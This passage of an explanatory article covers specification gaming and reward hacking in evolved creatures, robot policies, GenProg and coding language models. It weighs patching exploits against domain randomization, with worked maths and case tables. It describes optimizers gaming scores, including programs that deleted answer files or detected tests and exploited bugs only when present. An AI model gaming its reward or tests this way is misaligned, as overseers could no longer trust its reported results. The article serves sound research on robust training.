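# Randomizing simulators and tests instead of patching single exploits

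## Two ways to respond when an optimizer exploits a bug

Randomizing a simulator or a test means changing some of its details at random each time a program runs in it, such as the friction of a floor, the delay in a motor or the order of the test items. One reason engineers do this is that automated search tends to find the flaws in any fixed set-up and settle on behaviour that scores well because of them. For example, a robot that evolved in a faulty simulator may cross the virtual floor at great speed without taking a step. Its designers can then repair the fault, or they can vary the conditions so that no single fault reliably raises the score. Designers face this choice whenever a computer searches for behaviour that scores well, whether they work with evolved robots, digital organisms, game-playing programs or language models that write code.

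### Optimizers, policies and simulators

An optimizer produces candidate solutions, scores them, and uses the scores to decide what to produce next. An evolutionary algorithm copies the candidates in a population that score best, makes small random changes to the copies, and scores the new generation. The score is called fitness. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls. Reinforcement learning usually works on one candidate at a time. The candidate acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

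The optimizer usually adjusts a policy, which is a rule that turns observations, such as joint angles or the pixels of a game screen, into actions, such as motor torques or button presses. Roboticists also call a policy a controller.

Policies need a lot of practice, and real robots are slow, expensive and breakable, so most of the practice takes place in a simulator. A simulator is a program that repeatedly calculates the next state of a virtual world from its current state and the policy's latest action. Each calculation advances the world by a few milliseconds, called the time step. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues of how policies move from simulation to real machines, notes that modern simulators can run thousands of virtual robots at once. A trial is one run of a policy in one setting, from start to finish, and a score usually averages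 several trials.

In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) write a policy's expected score as J(θ, ξ), where θ is the set of numbers that define the policy and ξ is the set of simulator settings, such as masses, friction coefficients and time delays. Ordinary training holds ξ fixed and searches for the θ with the highest J. The formula doesn't distinguish a θ that scores well by walking from one that scores well because the simulator is wrong at that particular ξ.

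### Why search finds bugs

An exploit is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the designers intended. It is also commonly called reward hacking or specification gaming. It needs no intent to cheat, because the optimizer responds only to the score. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of language models that write software, describes training as reinforcing whatever satisfies the reward, just as it would reinforce a real solution. The learning algorithm is working as it should, so Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, blame the way designers specify the task, which for them includes the training environment as well as the reward.

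Intent is harder to judge with language models, since they may well have read about cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants bugs in test environments on purpose, acknowledges that it is not always possible to tell whether a model exploited a bug deliberately. A weak model may trigger one by accident. This is a good reason to define an exploit by its result rather than by the model's motives.

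Search often finds bugs, even though they are rare, partly because using a loophole is often functionally simpler than achieving the outcome the designers wanted, as Lehman and colleagues observe. Walking takes balance and coordination over many joints, whereas a twitch that triggers a faulty calculation may need only one. An optimizer also tries thousands or millions of candidates, and a single accidental success is enough for the exploit to spread, because the next round consists largely of variations on it.

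Better algorithms do not solve this problem. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a worse one would miss. A simulator may therefore still have exploitable bugs even if an older method produced the intended behaviour in it.

### Repairing the flaw or varying the conditions

Suppose a team trains a simulated two-legged walker, and the score is the distance it covers in ten seconds. The simulator advances in time steps of exactly 10 milliseconds and checks for collisions only at the end of each step. At that step length, a heel that strikes the floor at a certain speed is already slightly below the surface when the check takes place. The code pushes it back out, and pushes too hard. After a few hours of training the walker has stopped walking. It taps one heel very fast and skids along on the free energy. (The walker is invented,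 but Lehman and colleagues report real simulated creatures that drew thrust from faulty collision code and from too coarse a time step.)

One response is a point fix, or patch. A programmer corrects the line that calculates the push, or subtracts points whenever a foot goes below the floor. A correct patch removes this exploit and leaves the rest of the simulator unchanged. But somebody first has to notice the skidding and trace its cause, and the patch does nothing about bugs that nobody has found yet.

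The other response is to randomize the simulator and leave the faulty line as it is. The team draws a new time step for each trial, for example between 5 and 15 milliseconds, and perhaps a new friction coefficient, body mass and motor delay as well. A heel tap that depends on a 10-millisecond step gives the walker no push at 7 and throws it over at 13. Over many trials, tapping now gets a large score occasionally and a poor one otherwise, while plain walking nearly always gets a moderate score. If walking has the higher average score, training moves towards it, even if nobody knew about the bug. Which average is higher depends on how often the bug still works and how much it adds to the score. Randomizing also makes the task harder, since one policy must now cope with many slightly different worlds.

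Applied to a simulator, this is domain randomization. In the notation of Muratore and colleagues, the quantity to maximize changes from J(θ, ξ) at one fixed ξ to

J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from a distribution p(ξ),

where E stands for the average over the draws. That outer average is the key difference from ordinary training. The designers choose p(ξ), and with it how wide the variation is and which settings vary at all. Most projects draw the settings once per trial and keep them constant until it ends. Muratore and colleagues give a homely reason with a stack of cubes: anyone who changed the cubes' sizes in mid-trial, without moving them, would leave them floating apart or stuck inside one another.

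Robotics has a broader version of the same choice. Simulators are approximate, so a policy trained in one generally does worse on the real robot, a loss called the reality gap. (Aljalbout and colleagues reserve that term for the difference between the two environments and call the loss the performance gap.) Their survey divides the remedies into methods that reduce the gap by improving the simulator and methods, such as domain randomization, that accept the gap and make the policy robust to it. The main way to improve the simulator is system identification, which uses measurements of the real robot to set the simulator's parameters accurately. Unlike a patch, it can correct many errors before any of them causes trouble, but it also depends on people making the simulator accurate where it matters. Muratore and colleagues report a consensus that greater accuracy alone will not close the gap.

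### Artefact exploits and objective exploits

The skidding walker depends on a mistake in the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case that involved no bug. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which did raise the bottom face, so it earned the reward.

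The walker's trick is an artefact exploit, which depends on a flaw in the simulator, the hardware or the test set-up. The flipped block is an objective exploit, which depends on what the score rewards and so works in every setting that uses the same score. Artefacts can also be physical. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such episodes, describes an evolutionary algorithm that was set to build an oscillator from electronic parts but instead configured a radio receiver and amplified signals from nearby computers.

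This distinction follows the literature fairly closely. Lehman and colleagues separate misspecified fitness functions from what they call unintended debugging, in which evolution exposes hidden software or hardware faults. Dharna and colleagues separate a flawed reward, which is remedied by revising what the agent is rewarded for, from a flawed environment, which is remedied by fixing its bugs and enforcing the constraints designers left unstated.

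Whether randomization helps depends on the kind of exploit. One can identify the kind by keeping the scoring rule, changing everything else, and checking whether the behaviour still scores well. The heel tap fails at a different time step. The flipped block would presumably still collect its points on a slippery table, under different lighting, or with a heavier arm. NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new dungeon for every play, comes close to a natural experiment. Its real goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface. Dharna and colleagues describe how, in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents instead stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over, because the game score rewards kills. Changing the dungeon every time didn't stop this, since the scoring rule stayed the same. It would be unfair to count such a case as a failure of randomization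 against bugs, and equally wrong to expect more randomness to fix it.

Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between their two categories fuzzy, and some cases are hard to place. In one benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II, the learning agents ran out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle competently. The case counts as a flaw in the environment because the researchers fixed it by changing the boundary logic. If they had penalized the hand-over instead, Dharna and colleagues would have classed it as a flaw in the reward. Under the test of changing everything but the score, it is clearly an artefact exploit, because the trick stops working once the hand-over stops.

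The boat-racing game CoastRunners is harder to classify. The boat circled a lagoon, hitting targets that kept reappearing, and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 percent higher than human players on average. The flaw is in the score, which rewards hitting targets but not finishing. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle on a course without the lagoon, so varying the courses might have suppressed the behaviour without fixing the score.

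### What counts as success

A remedy has worked if the intended behaviour appears on the real machine or in settings that training did not use. A high training score cannot show this, because an exploit also produces one. In work on the StarCraft benchmark, researchers took rising rewards for progress until they looked at what the agents were doing. Dharna and colleagues also describe a case in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a policy inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. In some trials, the policy moved in ways that kept the imitation monsters from ever firing, a trick that was useless in the real game.

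Aljalbout and colleagues measure transfer by the performance gap, the absolute difference between a policy's expected score in simulation and its expected score in reality. The gap is useful, but a policy that fails equally in both places has a gap of zero. The gap can also miss an objective exploit, because flipping the block would earn the same reward on a real table. It therefore needs to be paired with some measure of the task itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the method, advises logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. The simplest is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task. Aljalbout and colleagues warn, however, that two policies with equal success rates may differ a good deal in how badly they fail.

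Games and programming tasks often have no physical machine on which to test a solution, so the evidence has to come from new levels or new tests. These help only if they vary something an exploit might depend on. A thousand new simulator settings that all run the same faulty collision code will not expose the fault unless one of them happens to disturb it.

### Why the comparison is hard to make

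A clear estimate of how often randomization has produced the intended behaviour after point fixes failed would require many projects with the same history, and such histories are scarce. In each project, developers would have patched an exploit and then seen another exploit or continued failure. They would then have added randomization without changing the rest of the system, and checked the result outside the training conditions.

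Publishing habits are partly responsible. Lehman and colleagues complain that papers by convention report the final successful experiments as if there had been no others, so failed patches go unreported. Their own collection includes some of them, but they chose its 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" selection, and nobody submits a story about a patch that worked without incident. Counts from such a collection can show that something happens, but not how often.

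Robotics has better measurements, but successful projects tend to use every approach at once. The standard recipe in Aljalbout and colleagues' survey is to reduce the gap between simulation and reality as far as possible, train with methods that overcome what remains, test on the real robot, then adjust the simulator and train again. This is sensible engineering advice, but when the robot walks, nobody can say which step was responsible.

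In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) note that existing work typically studies system identification and domain randomization separately. They compared the two on a simulated pendulum, using a second simulator with a mass and length hidden from the learner to stand in for reality. Scores were negative, with values nearer zero better. Training on the wrong assumed values gave about −771. Randomizing over the whole plausible range, which included the true values, gave −749, no real improvement. Training on values measured in ten runs on the hidden pendulum, without randomization, gave −344.

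Measurement clearly outperformed randomization, but the experiment favored measurement. Only two numbers were unknown, and both simulators ran the same equations, so measurement could in principle remove the whole error. Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge that randomization may be more useful where no choice of parameters can make the simulator match the real system. The policy also had no bug to exploit, so the result applies to inaccurate simulators and only indirectly to cases like the walker with the twitching heel.

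## What happened after single exploits were patched

A patched exploit might return in another form, since the same search is still running and the scoring has barely changed. The collection by Lehman and colleagues allows a rough check, because several of the experimenters also reported how they responded to an exploit and what evolved next. In eight cases they responded with a point fix. Two of those fixes led to a new exploit, while the other six seem to have worked, though not always at the first attempt.

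### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, developing their bodies and the networks that drove their joints at the same time. To get them to walk, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Tall, rigid bodies evolved that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to keep their speed up. Falling turned the potential energy of a tall body into speed without any need for legs.

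Sims kept speed as the score but changed the start of the trial. He ran each simulation with friction and muscle forces switched off until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, then began measuring its speed. By then, a tower-shaped creature had already collapsed. After this change, creatures evolved that crawled, hopped, inched along or rocked themselves forward by swinging a limb. Few of them walked in the everyday sense, but Sims was looking for any kind of movement over land.

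He had to deal with falling again when he made pairs of creatures compete for a cube. As before, he let their bodies settle first. He also started each one behind a slanting plane, so that taller creatures had to begin farther from the cube. This was only partly effective. Some creatures still reached the cube by falling forward onto it, and one lunge may be enough to win such a contest.

Peter Krcah later used a different simulator to breed creatures that jumped as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of mass reached. This mostly worked, producing creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. But occasionally it produced a tall, motionless tower, whose centre of mass was high from the start. Krcah changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground, so a motionless tower scored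 nothing.

In the next experiments, some very tall creatures scored nearly ten times better than before. According to Lehman and colleagues, Krcah had to watch them move to find out why. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The foot was the block that had started lowest, so the creature got a very high score for jumping without actually jumping.

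Both men were dealing with potential energy. Sims removed it before scoring began, whereas Krcah left it in place and changed which point he measured. A falling pole can raise one end by lowering the other. Sims had scored his jumpers by the height of the creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, a toppling pole would have earned almost nothing, because one end is always near the ground. Sims's score and Krcah's sound nearly the same, so it would be easy to choose the wrong one. Lehman and colleagues don't mention Krcah trying a third score.

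### How an integration error supplies free energy

Sims's swimmers exploited the simulator itself. A simulator has to work out how forces change a body's motion over time, a calculation called numerical integration. Sims first used the simplest version, the Euler method. For each time step of length h it calculates:

new position = old position + h × old velocity

new velocity = old velocity + h × old acceleration

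Both lines use values from the start of the step. To see the problem this causes, suppose a 1-kilogram body part is attached to a springy joint with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, and the time step is 0.01 seconds. Someone pulls the part 1 metre from its resting position and lets go. At that moment the part is not moving, and the joint stores ½ × 100 × 1², or 50 joules.

The simulator updates the position first. The old velocity is zero, so the part stays where it is and the spring keeps its 50 joules. The simulator then updates the velocity. The spring pulls with a force of 100 newtons, which accelerates the 1-kilogram part at 100 metres per second squared, so after 0.01 seconds it is moving at 1 metre per second. Its kinetic energy is ½ × 1 × 1², or 0.5 joules, which brings the total to 50.5 joules. A real spring would have supplied that energy by relaxing a little, and the total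 would have stayed at 50 joules.

The same thing happens at every step. For a part of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at position x and with velocity v, the energy after one step is

½m(v − hkx/m)² + ½k(x + hv)² = (1 + h²k/m) × (½mv² + ½kx²).

The last bracket is the energy before the step, so each step multiplies the energy by 1 + h²k/m. In the example, the energy grows by 1 percent per step, so after one second, or 100 steps, the part has about 2.7 times its starting energy. On a joint 100 times softer, the part swings ten times more slowly and its energy grows by only about 1 percent in a second, which the drag of the water would easily hide. If the part on the stiff joint weighs 100 grams instead of a kilogram, the gain rises to 10 percent per step.

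Small, fast-moving parts therefore gain the most energy. This fits Lehman and colleagues' report that the creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly and swam at unrealistic speeds. In Sims's simulated water, a faster surface met more resistance, so a limb with surplus energy also pushed harder.

Sims's jumpers used a different fault, an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when it knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a particular way. Sims patched both faults, and the creatures then evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics. A video on his web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, includes outtakes of the cheating as well as the successful swimmers, walkers and jumpers.

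The simulator Sims eventually used had a more accurate integration method, which estimated its error and adjusted the time step to match. It also shortened the step when colliding bodies overlapped too deeply. These were probably the patches, and if so, they did much more than stop the twitching, because any motion too fast for the current time step would shorten the step, even a motion no creature had tried yet.

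### Vibrating robots and climbing robots

Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved robots made of small soft cubes. Some cubes swelled and shrank by 20 percent in volume, like muscle, and others were passive, like flesh or bone. They scored each robot by how far its centre of mass travelled in ten muscle cycles.

To save computing time, the simulator used a longer, less accurate time step for robots with fewer cubes, which it treated as more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cubes. Their time step was so long that their lowest cubes sank into the floor before the simulator detected the contact. The force that pushed the cubes back out supplied free energy, much as it did for the invented walker with the twitching heel, and the robots vibrated quickly across the ground.

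The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted the time-step calculation so that cubes sank into the ground less. Because they made all three changes, nobody can say which was necessary. Lehman and colleagues say the changes were meant to make the results more realistic, but don't describe what happened next. The best evidence of the outcome is the published robots, which presumably come from the repaired simulator. Cheney and his co-workers did 35 runs of 1,000 generations under each set of conditions, and got some robots that crept like inchworms and others that galloped rather like dogs.

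One of their gaits, the Jitter, looks a little suspicious. Robots with this gait moved by bouncing their often large rear sections up and down. In a reprint of the paper, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2014) note that the Jitter never evolved in runs without a penalty on the robot's body. The other runs penalized the number of cubes, of muscle cubes or of connections between cubes. Under the first of these penalties, a robot that used 400 of the 1,000 possible cubes scored only 60 percent of the distance it travelled. All three penalties tend to favour smaller bodies, which the old exploit needed.

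This may be a coincidence. The Jitter robots had long bodies, and muscle cubes can make a robot bounce even without a faulty floor. Rerunning the same robots with half the time step would be a simple check. If they travelled just as far, the bouncing would probably be genuine.

In NERO, a video game released in 2005, robot soldiers evolve while the game is running, and players put up walls to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots kept evolving a wiggle that let them climb up the walls and over the top. The cause was a little-known bug in Torque, the game's engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

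A repair of this kind protects only the program that contains it. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which describes a new version of Sims's system for ordinary PCs, points out deficiencies and pitfalls in off-the-shelf physics engines. Researchers who switch to another engine escape the old bugs but face new ones they don't yet know about.

### Impossible molecules and empty lists

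William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, ideally a new molecule like the buckyball, which is hollow and football-shaped. The search scored each arrangement using the physicists' own model of the forces between carbon atoms, which they had checked thoroughly. It placed every atom at the same point, and the model gave this impossible arrangement a very low energy.

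The physicists patched the model so that atoms could no longer coincide. The next result also had a very low energy, but it broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Presumably they had checked the model on arrangements that a physicist would consider, while the search could try any set of coordinates. The patch ruled out one kind of bad arrangement, and nobody knew how many others there were.

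GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software. A user supplies tests of correct behaviour, and GenProg scores a candidate repair higher the more tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

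In other experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers kept in text files. One candidate deleted the files. The scoring function gave a perfect score when the files were missing, so every other candidate in the population got one too. In a third project, the researchers limited processor time to stop programs from running out of control. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. The limit failed because it measured only computation, and the researchers also cared about how long they had to wait.

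Lehman and colleagues report that in all these cases the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the score or forbidding certain actions. They don't say how many attempts this took, but "eventually" suggests more than one.

### Counting the outcomes

Sorted by what the designers changed, the eight cases look like this:

| Case | What the fix changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
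| Sims's falling walkers | Start of the trial | Crawling, hopping and other gaits |
| Sims's twitching swimmers | Physics | Swimming without free energy |
| Sims's self-striking jumpers | Physics | Jumping without the collision error |
| Cheney's vibrating robots | Physics and minimum body size | Inching and galloping |
| NERO's wall-climbers | Physics | Walking around walls |
| GenProg's false repairs | Score and permitted actions | Working repairs, eventually |
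| Krcah's towers | Score | Somersaulting poles |
| Punch's carbon atoms | Physics | Another impossible structure, then the end of the project |

Six successes out of eight is a rough figure that depends on what counts as a case. It becomes four out of six if Sims's three exploits are counted as one project, and eight out of ten if GenProg's three exploits are counted separately. Most of the point fixes eventually worked on any of these counts, so it is wrong to say that patching simply fails, at least in this collection.

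The table leaves out two experiments in which randomization was among the remedies, one on learning which foods were poisonous and one using digital organisms in a system called Avida. It also leaves out exploits for which Lehman and colleagues report no fix. In a simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier, for instance, the evolved controllers braked with so much force that the number overflowed and the program recorded a force of zero. A tic-tac-toe player on an unlimited board won many games by making a move so far away that its opponents ran out of memory. Lehman and colleagues also report no fix for the exploits that evolved in the Atari game Q\*bert. Some of the researchers may have tried a patch, and others may have left the exploit alone.

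How the stories were collected and chosen matters more than the arithmetic. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers and made the contributors of the chosen stories co-authors. They describe the accounts as first-hand and fact-checked, which gives some protection against invented or exaggerated stories. Choosing the most striking stories may exaggerate how often exploits come back, but it may also understate it, since people who abandoned a project after several failed patches have less reason to send in their story.

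There was no follow-up either, so a success in the table generally means that the experimenters looked at what evolved next and were satisfied. Krcah's second exploit was easy to spot because it raised the score nearly tenfold. An exploit that raised it by 5 percent might have gone unnoticed, and the case would then have counted as a success. Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to watch the simulated solutions regularly, which helps them catch somersaults but is less useful for subtle errors.

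### Why some fixes held

Correcting the physics worked in four of five cases and other fixes worked in two of three, which is too few cases to show that either kind of fix works better. Sims's swimmers and the NERO robots behaved properly once the physics was right, but Punch's physicists corrected the physics and got another impossible structure. Krcah reworded the score and got somersaults, while GenProg's users changed scores and rules and succeeded.

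Whether the fix removed the cause of the high score seems to matter more. Sims took away the potential energy that every falling creature needed, whatever its shape. A better integration method takes away the free energy from any rapid motion, and the NERO repair ended the climbing because the bug was the only way up the wall. Krcah ruled out standing still and the physicists ruled out coincident atoms, but neither fix removed the cause. A tall body could still gain an advantage from its height, and the carbon model was still wrong about arrangements that nobody had checked.

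This explanation's weakness is that it is much easier to apply in hindsight, because a fix that holds will always look as if it dealt with the cause. Krcah's second score was a sensible response to the towers, and the physicists had no list of the other laws their model might break. The explanation is most convincing for Sims and Krcah, who faced nearly the same trick and used clearly different remedies.

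Some of the difference between success and failure in the table may also come from how long people were willing to keep trying, which depends on how much effort each new round takes. The physicists gave up after a single patch. If GenProg's users had given up after the first empty list, their case would count as a failure too. In the Avida experiment, Charles Ofria needed several attempts before a fix held, and randomizing the test inputs was one of the attempts that fell short.

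Lehman and colleagues don't report that anyone tried randomization on either of the two failures, so its effect on them is unknown. It would probably not have helped Krcah, because a pole topples under any reasonable gravity or friction, and its foot rises each time. For the carbon atoms, randomizing the constants in the energy model would have helped only if some of the random values had given the impossible arrangements a high energy.

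## When varied conditions make an exploit unprofitable

Training on a randomized simulator maximizes the average of J(θ, ξ) over the settings ξ. It therefore stops the invented walker from tapping its heel only if the bug fails often enough that tapping earns less, on average, than walking.

### The break-even point

Suppose the tap works in a fraction p of the settings. It scores G where it works and L where it doesn't, while walking scores H everywhere. Tapping has the lower average when

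pG + (1 − p)L < H.

If G is 100, L is 0 and H is 60, the left side is 100p, so tapping has to work in more than 60 percent of settings to beat walking. Suppose tapping works only at time steps between 9 and 11 milliseconds. If the designers draw the time step evenly from 5 to 15 milliseconds, p is 0.2 and tapping averages 20, which is worse than walking. If they more cautiously draw it from 9 to 12, p is two-thirds and tapping averages 67, so the walker keeps tapping.

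The break-even value of p is (H − L)/(G − L), and randomization can change H as well as p. If slippery floors cut the walking score to 40, the tap needs to work in only 40 percent of settings to break even. Randomization is also less effective against a very lucrative bug. Even without that drop in the walking score, a tap worth 1,000 points beats walking if it works more than 6 percent of the time. Designers can raise the break-even value by penalizing falls. In the original example, it rises to 80 percent if a failed tap loses 100 points instead of earning nothing.

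Each version of a trick has its own p, and the search tries many versions. A slower, firmer tap might earn only 90 points but work from 7 to 14 milliseconds. Over the range from 5 to 15 milliseconds, it would average 63 points, which is more than walking earns. So even if designers show that one kind of tap scores worse than walking, another kind may still score better.

### Policies that check for the bug

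The calculation assumes that the walker taps in every setting. It could instead tap once, notice whether the floor pushes back, and walk if nothing happens. If the check is free and always right, this policy scores 100 where the bug works and 60 elsewhere. With p at only 0.1, its average is

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64,

which beats walking. This is a conditional exploit, and variation alone does not remove it. Its advantage over walking is p(G − H), which is positive whenever the bug works at all and pays more than walking. Reducing p to 0.01 shrinks the advantage from 4 points to 0.4 but never makes it negative.

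Mistakes can make the conditional exploit worse than always walking. Each time the policy mistakes a normal floor for a faulty one, it taps instead of walking and loses the 60 points it would have earned. With p at 0.1, the conditional exploit beats always walking only if the policy makes this mistake on fewer than about 7 percent of normal floors. With p at 0.01, the limit is about 0.7 percent. Exploiting a rarer bug requires a better detector and gives less reward for developing one, so variation may well discourage conditional exploits even though it can't rule them out.

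Most projects keep the settings constant throughout a trial, which makes detection easier because what the walker learns from its first tap stays true until the trial ends. Charles Ofria's digital organisms detected when they were in a test, and some robot policies infer the physics from their first movements. On a real floor the walker would find no bug and would walk normally, so an exploit used only when the bug is present may do a robot no harm beyond inflating its simulated score. Such an exploit is more worrying if the walker mistakes a springy carpet for the bug, or if the final test in a programming task has the same flaw as the training tests.

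### Lucky draws

Training relies on scores from a limited number of trials, which can differ from the true averages. When p is 0.5, a walker that always taps has a true average of 50. In a ten-trial evaluation, it beats walking if the bug works at least seven times, which has about a 17 percent chance of happening. In a hundred-trial evaluation, the bug has to work at least 61 times, and the chance of that is under 2 percent.

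A 17 percent chance matters when a search has many candidates. If an evolving population contains 100 tappers and each gets its own ten settings, about 17 of them will outscore the walkers and be copied into the next generation. If the programmers then draw fresh settings, most of those tappers will fail to outscore the walkers again, and the chance of the same tapper succeeding three times in a row is about half a percent. If the programmers instead draw ten settings once and use them for the whole search, a tapper that does well on them by luck will keep its advantage in every generation.

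Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimization bias. Let Ĵₙ(θ) be a policy's average score over n drawn settings. For any policy chosen in advance this estimate is right on average, so E[Ĵₙ(θ)] = J(θ). The trouble comes from picking the policy with the highest estimate. Let θ* be the policy with the best true average. Whatever the n settings happen to be, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for θ*:

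max Ĵₙ(θ) ≥ Ĵₙ(θ*).

Averaging both sides over every possible draw of n settings gives

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ J(θ*) = max J(θ).

The bias is the left side minus the right. It can't be negative because the maximum is a convex function, and by Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average.

When designers choose between walking and always tapping, again with p at 0.5, the best true average is 60. If they compare the two in a single setting, the winner scores 100 half the time and 60 half the time. Its average score is therefore 80, a bias of 20 points above the best true average. The bias falls to 2.4 points with ten settings and to 0.04 with a hundred.

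Muratore and colleagues prove that, on average, adding settings never increases the bias. A policy's average score over n + 1 settings equals the mean of the n + 1 averages found by leaving out one setting at a time. Choosing the best policy separately for each of these smaller sets gives a mean at least as high as using one policy for all of them. The expected best score on n + 1 settings is therefore no higher than on n.

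### A rule for when to stop training

Nobody can calculate the bias directly, because that would require the true averages. Muratore and his co-workers instead estimate how much better another policy could do, and stop training when that estimate is small enough. Their algorithm, SPOTA, first trains a candidate policy on five randomly drawn simulators. It then makes 20 copies of the candidate and trains each copy further on its own newly drawn simulators.

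SPOTA compares each retrained copy with the candidate on the simulators that the copy trained on, which deliberately favours the copy. Both get the same starting positions and sensor noise. If the copies do only slightly better, the candidate probably has little to gain from training on more settings of the same kind. If a copy does worse, SPOTA looks for a better one among the other 19, and counts the difference as zero if it finds none. It then resamples the differences 1,000 times to calculate an upper limit, with about 95 percent confidence, on the candidate's average shortfall. Training ends if this limit is below a threshold the designers chose. Otherwise SPOTA trains a new candidate on a larger set of simulators.

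The method was tested on two laboratory machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. For the plate, it randomized 21 settings, including gravity, the ball's mass, the efficiency of the motors and a delay of up to 60 milliseconds. Both tasks gave at most one point per 2-millisecond step. The final policy for the plate had a limit of about 46 points, against a threshold of 50, and the one for the cart had a limit of about 55, against a threshold of 60.

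Policies trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's values solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they succeeded in only 2 of 40 trials with the ball and in none of 10 with the pole. The SPOTA policies transferred in most cases without further training.

This is good evidence for randomization but weaker evidence for the stopping rule, because policies from EPOpt, a different randomized method without the rule, mostly transferred too. No one tried the obvious point fix of measuring the machines more carefully. Muratore and his co-workers suspect that friction may explain the failures with the ball, and they didn't identify a specific simulator bug that the failed policies had exploited. The rule also takes a lot of computation, since each round trains 21 policies to keep one.

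### Scoring the bad cases

A policy can have the higher average score and still fail regularly. If the tap works in 70 percent of settings and scores 0 in the rest, it averages 70 and beats walking, which scores 60 in every setting. Scoring each policy only on its worst tenth of settings reverses the order, because tapping then gets 0 and walking still gets 60. Tapping loses whenever the share of worst settings used for scoring is below three-quarters.

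In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) ran a policy in 240 randomly drawn simulators each round and updated it using the lowest-scoring fraction of the trials. Statisticians call the average over such a fraction the conditional value at risk. Using only these trials from the start made learning unstable, so they used all the trials for the first 100 rounds and the worst fraction for the next 100.

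The tests used a simulated one-legged hopper and varied its mass, its joint damping and inertia, and the friction of the ground. A score above about 2,500 roughly means the hopper moves forward for the whole trial without falling.

| Training | Mean score | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average settings | 1,710 | 414 |
| Randomized, all trials | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| Randomized, worst tenth of trials | 3,063 | 2,848 |

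Training on the worst tenth of trials instead of all of them lowered the mean score by about 5 percent and more than doubled the 10th percentile. That is an excellent trade for a robot that breaks when it falls. The method also helped with an error in something that training had not randomized. Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the hopper's mass fixed in training and changed it in testing. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though the range was narrower than when they had varied the mass in training too.

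A worst-case objective goes further and scores each policy only on the setting where it performs worst. Nobody can list every way a simulator could be wrong, so in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained a second policy, the adversary, to push the simulated robot off balance. The adversary's reward was the robot's score with the sign reversed. They trained the two in turn, holding one fixed while the other learned. The resulting robots generally coped better with unfamiliar masses and friction than robots trained without an adversary. Designers still have to limit the adversary's strength because, as Pinto and colleagues note, an unreasonably strong one can always prevent the robot from doing the task, so the robot cannot learn it.

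A policy can also come to rely on the regular behavior of a single adversary. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot walking east in a wind that an adversary controls. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and may become unstable when the wind drops. They found something similar in simulated hoppers and other robots. Policies trained against one adversary scored well against it, but poorly against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against three adversaries, with one chosen at random for each trial, still performed well against unfamiliar ones.

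Compared with adversaries, ordinary randomization of mass and friction gave mixed results. On the hopper, randomization raised the average score over a range of test settings from 1,182 to 2,662, while three adversaries raised it to 2,039. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, randomization lowered the score by 32 percent, from 5,659 to 3,864, while five adversaries raised it to 6,323. The randomized policy had become good at running on slippery floors but much worse elsewhere.

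Vinitsky and colleagues' results suggest that the averaged objective, which they suspected, can't be the main reason randomization did worse here. They trained the randomized half-cheetah on the same range of settings used in this test. The policy trained without randomization had a higher average over that range, so it was the better policy by the averaged objective. Training apparently failed to find a policy that good once the settings varied, and they partly attribute the result to such difficulties. When they shifted the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5 times normal, randomization gave the most robust policy. Whether randomization helps can therefore depend on the range chosen, even when nothing is wrong with the score.

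### When the revealing settings are rare

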